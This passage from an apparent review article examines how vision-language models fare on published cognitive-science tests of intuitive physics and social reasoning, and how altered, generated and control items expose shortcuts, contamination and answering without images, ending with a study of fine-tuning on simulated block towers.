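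Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used 100 of these photographs. The models named the background colour almost perfectly, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did well at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom. GPT-4V judged stability slightly better than chance (p = 0.028, one-sided). Claude 3 Opus came second, but its result was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.078), and the other three did no better than guessing. The paper's introduction describes the two large models as "robustly above chance in two of the three domains", which is too strong for these results.

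The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.6 for GPT-4V, meaning that its odds of answering "falls" were 2.6 times higher for towers that fell than for towers that stood. If half of the 100 towers fell, GPT-4V was right at most about 62% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people. A hundred pictures are too few to establish such a small difference.

It is also hard to tell whether GPT-4V's weak result comes from poor vision or poor reasoning. The model could list the colours in order, so it detected the blocks. But a tower's stability depends on small sideways offsets, and none of the simpler questions tested whether the model could detect those.

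Much simpler networks had already matched people on these photographs. Lerer and colleagues generated 180,000 simulated towers, kept 12,288 for testing and trained image networks on the rest. The best network was right on 89.1% of new simulated towers. Networks first trained on ordinary photographs scored 66% to 69% on real towers, about as well as the ten people tested. A network without that earlier training did equally well on simulated towers but scored only 59.2% on real ones. When the team covered parts of a picture with a grey patch, the prediction changed most where the patch hid an unstable joint or a block holding the tower up, so the network was using relevant parts of the scene. But Lake and colleagues pointed out that it needed a lot of training to answer one narrow question about towers of two to four blocks.

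### The mental-simulation account

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed an explanation of how people judge towers in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. They suggested that the mind has something like the physics software in a video game, which it runs on an imperfect copy of the scene. The process has four steps:

1. The observer forms a three-dimensional mental copy of the tower.
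2. The observer shifts each block slightly at random, because its exact position is uncertain, and may add a small push, such as a breeze or a bump.
3. The observer lets the imagined physics run and notes what share of the blocks fall.
4. The observer repeats this a few times and averages the results.

If s is the true arrangement of the blocks, εᵢ the random disturbance in run i, and f the share of blocks that fall, the judgement after N runs is

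J = (1/N) × Σ f(s + εᵢ)

To test this, the team showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and asked them to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. The simulation's correlation with people's average ratings was highest, at 0.92, when it shifted the blocks by around 20% of their shorter side and added pushes about as strong as a light tap. Without any random disturbance, the simulation gave the physically correct answer every time, but the correlation dropped to 0.64.

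The disturbance also explains why people misjudged one tower that stood but was so delicately balanced that almost any shift would bring it down. It fell in nearly all the noisy simulations, and people rated it one of the least stable towers. Overall, people's answers were right 66% of the time, almost the same as for the wooden cubes.

Many theories could fit a single set of ratings, so Battaglia and colleagues used the same simulation, with its settings unchanged, for other questions. For 89% of towers, it predicted a direction of fall within 45 degrees of the one people expected. It also predicted how people's answers changed when some blocks were ten times heavier than others, and which colour of block they expected to fall off a table after a bump. A rival model based on features such as the tower's height did worse in every experiment. The team estimated from the variation in individual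 answers that people run only three to seven simulations per judgement.

*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on many tasks, but notes that sufficiently general rules might produce the same predictions. Battaglia and colleagues themselves found signs that people switch to rules of thumb when a simulation would require too much time and precision.

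A VLM could pass the tower test without simulating anything. One of Lerer and colleagues' neural networks ran no explicit simulation, yet its confidence had a correlation with people's judgements of 0.69 on photographs and 0.45 on simulated towers. According to Lake and colleagues, this match was weaker than the one Battaglia's team obtained with simulations. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) cites a direct comparison by Zhang and colleagues from 2016, which found that such networks could be more accurate than people although their physical understanding remained unlike people's.

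### Removing a block

The second experiment is about what holds a stack of blocks up. In *Mental Jenga*, Zhou, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of stable stacks of red blocks with one dark block among them. Some participants said how many red blocks would fall off the table if the dark block weren't there. Others rated how responsible the dark block was for the red ones staying on the table.

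Zhou and colleagues explain both answers by the same mental simulation. People imagine the stack without the dark block and simulate what would happen. The larger the share of red blocks that fall, the more responsible the dark block seems, so a block that keeps three out of four others on the table seems more responsible than one that keeps five out of ten. The simulation includes uncertainty about the blocks' positions, how they would collide, and how the dark block leaves the stack, since pulling it out would disturb the blocks above. As this explanation implies, one group's ratings closely followed the other group's predictions. The idea is part of a wider theory of counterfactual judgement that also covers collisions.

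Most of the models had trouble with the 42 pictures from the start. The stacks contained between 6 and 19 blocks, and even Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate model at counting them, was off by more than one block on average.

The question about falling blocks gave the study's most favourable result. GPT-4V and Fuyu both came close to the accuracy of the human participants, although GPT-4V's answers differed significantly from the human average. Both models also beat a baseline that always guessed half the number of blocks, but if only a few blocks fall in most scenes, a model could do that by always giving the same low number. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did not compare the models with the best constant guess, which would have been a better test.

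On responsibility, four of the five models gave the same rating for every picture. Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus always answered 100, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50. Poor counting can't fully explain this, because Claude 3 Opus was the best at counting. It may have been unable to work out how much each block mattered, or the request for a bare percentage may have triggered a stock reply. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

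GPT-4V's ratings did vary, but they were almost unrelated to people's (R² = 0.027). This is surprising if GPT-4V predicted falling blocks well by imagining the stack without the dark block, because in people the two judgements go together. The study measured the two judgements differently, though, so this is only a hint that GPT-4V made its predictions some other way.

### Colliding balls

The third experiment adapts a design by the psychologist Albert Michotte, who studied when people see one object as causing another to move. In the 2017 version by Gerstenberg and colleagues, people watched ball A collide with ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. When people judged whether A had caused the outcome, their eyes moved to where B would have gone without the collision. This is some of the most direct evidence that people simulate alternatives when they think about causes. In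 later experiments, reported in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues found that people could judge causation very differently in two scenes with identical events if the outcomes without ball A would have differed.

The models were given 18 still pictures in which arrows showed the balls' paths. They had to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about what had happened, such as that ball B had missed the gate. They then rated a counterfactual statement in the same way: without ball A, ball B would have passed through the gate. People agreed closely with one another on both questions, especially the second, but only 14 people answered the first and 13 the second.

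No model's answers came close to matching people's. Claude 3 Opus's ratings of what had happened had a slight negative correlation with theirs. On the counterfactual question, GPT-4V answered 100 for every picture and LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave no valid answers. Although Fuyu had called the white background pink, it had the best score, with an R² of 0.185.

Fuyu's score is also suspect because some of its answers jumped from 0 to 100, or from 100 to 0, when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues removed the quotation marks around the letters A and B in the sentence that asked for the rating. A person who understood the scene wouldn't change their answer because of punctuation. GPT-4V changed its answer for only one picture, and Claude 3 Opus kept its ratings between 90 and 100. The team suggests that more capable models may be less sensitive to small changes in wording, but these results are poor evidence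 for that, because a model that gives nearly the same answer to every picture will look stable under any wording.

### An astronaut's route

The fourth experiment is about what a person's choices reveal. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) set out the theory behind it in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. It concerns how people think others make decisions, which may differ from how others really make them. According to the theory, people assume that others choose the plan with the highest utility U, which is the reward R they expect minus the cost C:

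U = R − C

An observer can work backwards from this. Having seen a person act, the observer asks which costs and rewards would have made that action the best choice. By Bayes' rule,

P(costs, rewards | action) ∝ P(action | costs, rewards) × P(costs, rewards)

The last term stands for what the observer already believed about the costs and rewards before seeing the action.

In the experiment, an astronaut walks to a base across coloured terrains that tire some astronauts more than others. Care packages lie along the way, and the astronaut may pick one up or ignore them. Participants see the route and rate how exhausting each terrain is for this astronaut and how much the astronaut likes each kind of package.

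In an invented example, an astronaut can reach the base by crossing four pink squares or by walking around them over eight yellow squares, and takes the longer way. If crossing a pink square takes effort p and crossing a yellow one takes effort y, then 8y must be less than 4p, so a pink square takes this astronaut more than twice as much effort as a yellow one. Later the astronaut walks six extra yellow squares to collect an orange package, so its reward must be more than 6y. On another trip, the astronaut ignores a white package that would have added only two yellow squares, so its reward must be less than 2y. From the routes alone, the observer can infer that the astronaut likes the orange package more than three times as much as the white one.

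Real observers are less certain than this because they allow for mistakes. A person may choose the worse of two almost equally good plans, so a single choice between them reveals little.

Young children reason this way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five-year-olds a puppet that chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The children recognised that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once. In another test, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both snacks equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

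The models did poorly on the astronaut pictures. All but GPT-4V struggled to count the packages, and Fuyu and LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave constant ratings for either the terrains or the packages. Claude 3 Opus's ratings for the packages had the strongest relation to people's average ratings, but even that was weak. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give no figure for how well people agreed with one another on this task, so it is unclear how much better a model could have done.

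Four examples in the study's supplement show what GPT-4V got wrong. In one picture, the astronaut passed the package on the left and collected the one on the right, and GPT-4V sensibly rated the astronaut's liking for the left package 2 out of 10 and the right package 7. In another, the astronaut collected the left package instead, but GPT-4V gave the same ratings. In two further pictures, the astronaut took a detour to avoid one terrain, yet GPT-4V rated both terrains as equally tiring. The team picked these pictures as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

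Limiting answers to a single number may have made GPT-4V look worse than it was. In a follow-up on 16 of the pictures, the team let the models reason step by step in up to 500 tokens. With this prompt, GPT-4V's package ratings matched people's better than in any other condition, but its terrain ratings tended to fall as people's rose. Fuyu only repeated garbled versions of the question. The team also tried describing the scene more simply, as a grid of squares, but this didn't reliably help either.

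### Helping or hindering

The last experiment, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, shows two figures in a grid with walls and boxes. The red figure has to reach a star within ten steps, and the blue figure pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder it. The reward-minus-cost theory extends naturally to this case, because a helper finds it rewarding when the other person does well, and a hinderer when the other person does badly. Participants rated what the blue figure intended and whether the red figure would have succeeded without the blue figure.

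People agreed strongly on both questions, which makes this the clearest failure in the study. The two commercial models named the background colour correctly in all 24 pictures but had trouble counting the boxes, although there were never more than three. LLaMA-Adapter V2 always counted two. On the blue figure's intention, Otter's answers were very weakly related to people's, and Claude 3 Opus tended to give higher ratings for helping where people gave lower ones. The highest R² of any model on this experiment, 0.161, came from Otter's answers to the counterfactual question, which were negatively related to people's.

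### Memorisation, vision and the choice of models

All five experiments had already been published, so the models might have seen them in training. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues consider this very unlikely to have mattered. They argue that the problems require higher-level reasoning, so the models couldn't simply have memorised the solutions. They add that each experiment had only a few pictures, and that researchers usually store human answers and correct answers in data files separate from the pictures. Someone would have to match the two before a model could learn from them.

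The point about separate files is the more convincing one. Someone who remembers the answer to a reasoning problem can give it without reasoning. But memorisation is mainly a worry when a model does well, and these models mostly did badly. If a newer model scored highly on the same pictures, it would have to repeat its success on new ones to rule out memorisation, because the team has since put its data online and the descriptions of the experiments are now in a widely read journal.

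Schulze Buschoff and colleagues attribute part of the weak performance to poor basic vision, and the counting errors support this explanation. The pictures may also have contributed, because all except those of the towers were simple computer drawings. The team expected the models to do better on realistic images of people.

The choice of models allows few conclusions about what makes one better than another. Fuyu sometimes did as well as GPT-4V, which is thought to be about 200 times larger, and the team took this as a sign that size may not be the only thing that matters. However, the models differed in their training and in how much text they could produce, and Fuyu's best result depended on a pair of quotation marks. The team tested every model without further training, and suggested that future studies train models on human data to see whether their reasoning improves more generally.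 In 2025, some of the same researchers trained models on block towers to find out how far such learning carries over.

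## Altered versions of familiar tests, and what they show about pattern matching

Most of the five models in the 2023 study did not do well on published experiments. When a model does do well on one, researchers have to rule out that it passed by using a shortcut.

### Four ways to pass without the ability

A model's training data may have included the test item, a problem researchers call contamination. *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, reports that 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked for an example of the Sally-Anne test and its answer, both reproduced the story of the marble, the basket and the box and answered it correctly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included the published theory-of-mind tests on which it did as well as people. A model that can reproduce a story may also be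 able to reason about it, but its correct answer isn't evidence that it can. Researchers need an item that can't have been in the training data, such as an altered version with a different answer. The CogGym team also checked whether models recognised the titles of the studies it used.

A test picture may also resemble a famous one. Many web pages show two lines that look unequal and explain that they are the same length, so a model may answer "the same" for any similar picture. The control is a similar picture for which the familiar answer is wrong, such as one where the lines do differ in length.

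Sometimes a question's wording gives the answer away, which researchers can check by asking it without the picture. They can also remove the answer options. On the 1,400 questions about spatial relations in *SpatiaLab* (2026), every model's score dropped by around 10–25% when it had to write its own answer, partly because it could no longer pick the right option by chance. Without the options, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people.

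Finally, a model can score well by repeating one answer if that answer is usually right. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) asked three models to copy 15-by-15 grids in which 10.7% to 41.8% of the cells were black. A model that called every cell empty would be right on about 58% of cells in the fullest grid and 89% in the emptiest. The three models were right on 60–73% of cells, which may be no better than calling every cell empty. Their F1 scores, which measure how accurately they found the black cells and don't count correctly identified empty ones, were only 29–39%. These scores were 34 to 54 points higher when the pictures showed the same grids as typed characters, so the models seem to have relied on reading text. Test designers can guard against this shortcut by making each answer correct equally often, as with the block towers, or by comparing models with the best score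 that one repeated answer could get.

### Altered stories about false beliefs

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, a text-only model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details of those stories so that the right answer changed too.

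In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". In each of Ullman's versions, Sam has no good reason to believe the label.

| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
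| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. When Ullman then asked about Mark, the model gave a 99% probability that he also thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

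The results were sensitive to small details. In the story with the transparent bag, Ullman also had the model complete a sentence about which food Sam was delighted to have found, and "popcorn" was the most likely answer, at 58%. An earlier version of the paper reported a failure on this sentence too, but an accidental double space in the prompt had caused it. If one extra space can reverse an answer, a single probability is weak evidence of either success or failure.

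Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply. The analogy is imperfect, because people who know how to multiply also make mistakes on 213 × 261. GPT-3.5's errors are informative because it gave the answer to the original popcorn story on all four altered versions.

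### Pictures that only look like illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) applied the same idea to images. One of its ten illusions shows two circles of the same size, which look different because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. In Ullman's look-alike version, the two circles really do differ in size. All but one of the illusions also had a control picture that tested the same judgement without resembling the illusion.

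Eight models answered questions such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, usually recognised the real illusions but also called most of the look-alikes illusions. The other five gave mixed answers and often failed the plain controls. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", the three strongest models called all or nearly all of the look-alikes illusions. This result is weaker evidence, because the prompt was false and might mislead a person too.

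The three strongest models also mistook some of the plain control images for illusions, which Ullman had not expected. This makes the cause of their errors harder to identify. The models may have matched the look-alikes to famous pictures, or they may have learned that questions about which of two things is longer or brighter are usually trick questions. Either way, they did not answer by comparing the two things in the picture. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and ten illusions are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

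### Concept hacking

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, built a much larger test called CoreCognition. Its 1,503 questions, with pictures or videos, cover 12 abilities that develop during childhood, from knowing that hidden objects still exist to using tools. The order of the abilities follows psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development. The team tested 230 models with 11 prompts each.

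People averaged 87.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest among the models with published individual results, at 74.9%, and GPT-4o scored 69.3%. The models did better on abilities that children develop later. GPT-4o scored 97% on tool use, where people scored 92%, but only 53% on object permanence, where people scored 88%.

To find out whether correct answers came from shortcuts, the team used a method they call concept hacking. For 45 of the questions, they added a second picture that reversed the correct answer but kept irrelevant details the same. One original picture shows a bridge of constant width that seems to get narrower in the distance because of perspective. In the altered version, the correct answer is that the bridge does get narrower. A model that has learned to attribute the narrowing in such pictures to perspective will get the original right and the altered version wrong.

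| Original | Altered version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the ability |
| Right | Wrong | The model used a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | The model lacks the ability |

Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original tests but worse than chance on the altered versions. Others did the opposite, which suggests that they took the pictures at face value. Most models scored above chance on both versions. People did equally well on both, but almost none of the models did.

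A single pair is weak evidence under this scheme because a model can guess both pictures correctly. The 45 pairs are also spread over the test, which leaves too few to judge any one ability.

The team then fitted a line relating accuracy to model size for each ability. For seven of the nine abilities from the earlier stages, accuracy rose significantly less with model size than it did for the later abilities. On perspective-taking, larger models did worse. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models keep their deficits or rely more on shortcuts, rather than progressing towards understanding.

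That conclusion is too strong where shortcuts are concerned, because the team also found no straightforward relation between a model's size and how badly concept hacking affected it. The decline in perspective-taking also needs confirming. Of the 30 models with individual results, 23 score higher on judging intentions than on taking another's perspective. The other seven, including some of the largest open models, score much higher on perspective-taking. This clean split might come from how the results were recorded. Adding a short description of the tested concept to the prompt raised average accuracy by more than 6%, so some failures depended on the prompt, and the models that improved probably already had some of the relevant knowledge.

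### One question in eight wordings

Researchers can also keep the picture the same and change the question. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduced TableTest, a set of 4,032 computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. The pictures show every possible pair from 64 objects side by side, in both orders. The researchers used eight different wordings to ask which object was on the left or right.

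The three models were small and open, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and all have since been superseded. Each could name objects shown alone at least 96% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the two better models with the picture and with a written description of the same scene.

| Task | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a statement true or false | 86% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
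| Choose a true statement from four | 86% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44% | 85% | 43% | 86% |
| "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" | 98% | 98% | 85% | 100% |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 97% | 87% | 90% | 99% |
| Fill in both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 26% | 96% | 39% | 88% |
| Fill in one object: "The … is on the left side of the table" | 88% | 98% | 89% | 97% |
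| Fill in the relation: "A is to the … of B" | 74% | 93% | 84% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 almost always correctly identified whether A was to the left or right of B, but it usually failed when it had to supply both names. It could do the same task from a written description, so the instruction did not cause the failures. Two of the four statements were always false, so a model that guessed at random would pick a false one half the time. All three models did so more often.

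The third model, InstructBLIP, shows why a test should have as many false statements as true ones. It was right on 73% of true statements but only 23% of false ones, because it tended to answer "true" whatever the picture showed. Half the statements were false, so its overall accuracy was about 50%. If most had been true, it would have seemed to understand left and right.

The eight wordings differ in difficulty, since naming two objects in the right order is harder than choosing between "left" and "right". The chance of guessing correctly differs too. Khemlani and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would find all eight easy. The results show that success with one wording does not guarantee success with another, but the size of the gaps partly reflects these differences between the tasks.

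### Answering without the picture

Newer models can still answer many visual questions without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four large commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the questions from six widely used benchmarks. They removed the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. In a related test, the models often described the missing images in confident detail, including the numbers on car licence plates.

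The percentage includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 75% on four-option questions with the images, guessing without them would still earn about 25%, a third of that score. The models kept much more than a third, partly because of their general knowledge. That knowledge is useful for medical questions and isn't a flaw in the models, but rewarding it is a flaw in a test that claims to measure vision.

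The team trained a text-only language model with three billion parameters on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it did better than all the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can only have used the wording of the questions and regularities in how they were written. In a separate check, telling the large models the name of a benchmark raised their accuracy, which suggests that they had learned its patterns in training.

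To find questions that a model can answer without the image, researchers often tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when they left out the image without telling it. This check therefore misses some of these questions.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. A model that ignores the image can predict the training answers almost as well as one that uses it, and the training data never include missing or mismatched images. Across ten subject areas, the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so researchers have to check each test separately. Pairs like those in concept hacking offer some protection because both pictures come with the same question, so a model that ignores them has no basis for giving different answers.

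### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can use all the information in a puzzle and still solve it in a way its designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the finished grid, and compared both with human data.

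In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row, and one person wrote that as the rule. Claude received the colours as numbers, and its rule was to find the values that appear least often and return the second smallest. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it would fail if the colours changed.

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the team examined. The human figure is less certain because the team could not classify about 19% of people's rules.

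The comparison also gave people coloured pictures but gave the models numbers, and people might have used the numbers too if they had been given them. Beger and colleagues answer that earlier researchers had taken high scores on the number version as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that their own results undermine that inference.

When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how well they understood the rules. With programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often understood the rule but failed to apply it, partly because it misjudged the size of the grid.

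### Where current models stand

As of late 2026, the best models still fail simple questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, 58% of them with pictures. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that need the same skill. Every model answered every question six times.

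The main score estimates how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each of the four questions four times. If it answered question j correctly cⱼ times out of six, its score for the family is

C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four from six. The score is strict. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 has an accuracy of 96%, but its score for that family is 5/15, or 33%.

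The top five models were right on 96–98% of single tries and averaged 85.8% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable, at 92.4%. If errors were spread at random, an accuracy of 97% would give a family score of only about 61%. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few problems. This suggests that the models had the general skill and that something specific to that variant caused the failures.

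Another AI model judged that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

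*HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds that perception remains hard for models. Before its designers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 62% of the counting questions in all three attempts. Tests of current models therefore still need control questions about what is in the scene.

These scores do not represent performance in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a panel tested in mid-2026 had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were complete, so their own failures did not affect which questions were kept.

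### Replies to the altered tests

One reply is that people also fail altered items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the top models' accuracy on single tries. When a question asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty, the kind of mistake critics attribute to pattern matching in models. Ullman assumed that people would judge the look-alike pictures correctly, but admits that someone who knows the illusions might glance at one and give the familiar answer. Most people would surely do better than GPT-3.5 did on the altered stories, but neither of Ullman's studies tested people on the altered items.

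An alteration can also make an item harder. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story of the transparent bag in small steps to find out why models failed. They found that models often missed the common-sense inference that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. The altered story requires this extra step, so a failure may not mean that the model recited the original answer. But knowing that people learn things by seeing them is itself part of theory of mind, so this explanation does more to identify what the model lacks than to excuse its failure. It also does not apply to the question about Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

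Newer models may pass the old altered tests, as Ullman expected in 2023. Indirect evidence from late 2026 suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8% of wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a changed puzzle or accepting a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models. The rate on altered puzzles alone must be higher, because most of the questions contain no such trap.

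Passing Ullman's own stories would prove little about the newest models, because the stories have been public since February 2023. Ullman foresaw this problem and apologised in a footnote for making future researchers' work harder.

### Freshly generated items

Models may already have seen published test items, so one remedy is to write a template and have a program fill in new details for each test. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues did this in *INTUIT* for short written stories about physical and social events. Their program generated 5,760 items from 24 templates by varying the names, places and objects. Each template also includes a detail that can be switched to change the right answer. In one story, a person either drops a glass ornament or puts it down gently, while the four answer options stay the same. Separate questions check whether the model understood the story and knows, for example,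 that glass is fragile.

The team tested 147 people and four OpenAI models, since replaced by newer ones. On stories that required one inference, GPT-4o was about three percentage points less accurate than people. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped by a further 12 points when the story required the inference instead of the matched control answer, while people did about equally well on both. People found stories with two inferences much harder, and GPT-4o matched their overall accuracy on those. Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by up to six points, and extra spaces lowered it by one.

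In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new grid puzzles because the original ones had been public since 2023. They gave each puzzle ten test grids, so that a rule based on accidental details such as particular colours would probably fail on some of them. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5% on individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Even so, the models' internal representations grouped the puzzles by operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, across very different rules. The models had therefore learned something more general than the surface details of each puzzle, but they applied it unreliably.

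Generated items solve the problem of memorised answers, but a developer can train a model on thousands of examples from a public generator. Ullman declined to provide a generator because a model could learn to cover the range of likely examples without learning to reason about beliefs. The programs behind INTUIT are public, so if a future model scores highly, researchers would need to check whether its developer had trained it on their output. To protect their test, Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of its 544 questions private.

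## Training models on block towers and testing what carries over

Some researchers train models on generated test items to see what else improves. If practice on thousands of simulated towers teaches a model something about physics, the model should also do better on photographs of towers and on related questions. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues designed their 2025 study of block towers to measure this carryover, called transfer, in steps from very similar material to a different task.

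### Practice on simulated stacks

The team made its pictures in a simulated environment called Cubeworld, where a physics engine supplied the correct answers. Besides the towers of two to seven blocks, it generated pyramids for a second task, adapted from the earlier block-removal experiment. Each pyramid had two to five rows, or 3 to 15 blocks, and one of the blocks below the top was red. The question was, "If the red block was not there, would any other blocks fall?" A hundred people answered it for 80 pyramids and were right 72% of the time.

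The team used the two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, open models from 2024 that have since been replaced by newer ones. Before training, the larger model scored at about chance on towers and pyramids of every size. The team then trained separate copies on short towers (two to four blocks), tall towers (five to seven), small pyramids (three or six) and large pyramids (10 or 15). Each copy was trained on a set of 10,000 pictures with answers and went through the set ten times.

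Changing all the parameters of a model is expensive and can erase what it already knows. The team therefore used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer in the network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of numbers, W. Low-rank fine-tuning adds the product of two thin matrices, L₁ and L₂, and trains only those:

y = Wx + L₁L₂x

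Suppose W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million numbers. The thin matrices in this study were 16 numbers wide, so L₁ and L₂ would have 128,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Researchers call such an addition an adapter. The team put adapters in both the visual encoder and the language model, so training could change both how the model processed the picture and how it chose an answer.

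### Four tests, from near to far

The test closest to the training used new pictures of the same kind. The larger models were right on 61% to 91% of them, depending on the type and size of the stack. On short towers, models of both sizes were right 68% to 83% of the time, while people averaged 62% to 71%. Training on tall towers helped less, and the smaller model hardly improved. People also found tall towers harder, and were right on only 56% of those with seven blocks.

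Training also carried over to stacks of a different size, so the models had learned more than a rule tied to one height. On tall towers, models trained on short towers did better than untrained models and as well as models trained on tall towers, although their accuracy fell as the towers got taller. The pyramid models were about as accurate on new sizes as on the sizes they were trained on.

The third test used the 100 photographs of wooden towers from the 2023 study. The task and number of blocks matched the short simulated towers, and only the look of the pictures changed. The larger model trained on short towers was above chance only on photographs of four-block towers, and models trained in Cubeworld scored below chance at some heights. Scores were clearly lower than on the simulated towers, but the differences between heights are less certain. If the photographs divide evenly, there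 are only about 33 per height, and a model that guesses would score anywhere from about 33% to 67% on that many.

The last test kept the look of the pictures but changed the question. Models trained on towers had to answer the question about the red block, and models trained on pyramids had to judge towers. Neither group did well on the other task.

A fairly simple explanation for why training on towers didn't carry over to pyramids is that the models judged the stack in the picture without imagining the red block gone. Every pyramid is stable while the red block is in place, so a model that did this would always answer "No".

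The failure in the other direction is more surprising, because judging a removal requires judging stability. If the red block is in the bottom row of a three-block pyramid, the model has to judge whether the two blocks left after its removal will stand. A model that worked out its answers this way should be able to judge a two-block tower. The pyramid models probably relied on something else, such as the positions where removing a red block usually affects stability.

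The models could learn both tasks. Those trained on 5,000 examples of each did nearly as well on both tasks as the specialised models did on their single task. The jointly trained models also did somewhat better on the photographs, though still not at every height.

### Training on people's answers

The team also trained a model on people's answers instead of the correct ones, using one person's answer for each of the 10,000 pictures of short towers. Only 63.5% of these answers were correct, yet the model learned to predict which towers would fall, including taller ones. It was only slightly less accurate than the model trained on the correct answers. A likely reason is that many individual mistakes are random, so a model can't learn to predict them, while the correct answers follow a pattern.

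Some mistakes are common to many people, and a model can learn those. The table shows the average error consistency, κ, between the larger models and individual people.

| Training material | κ on simulated towers | κ on photographs | κ on pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short towers, correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
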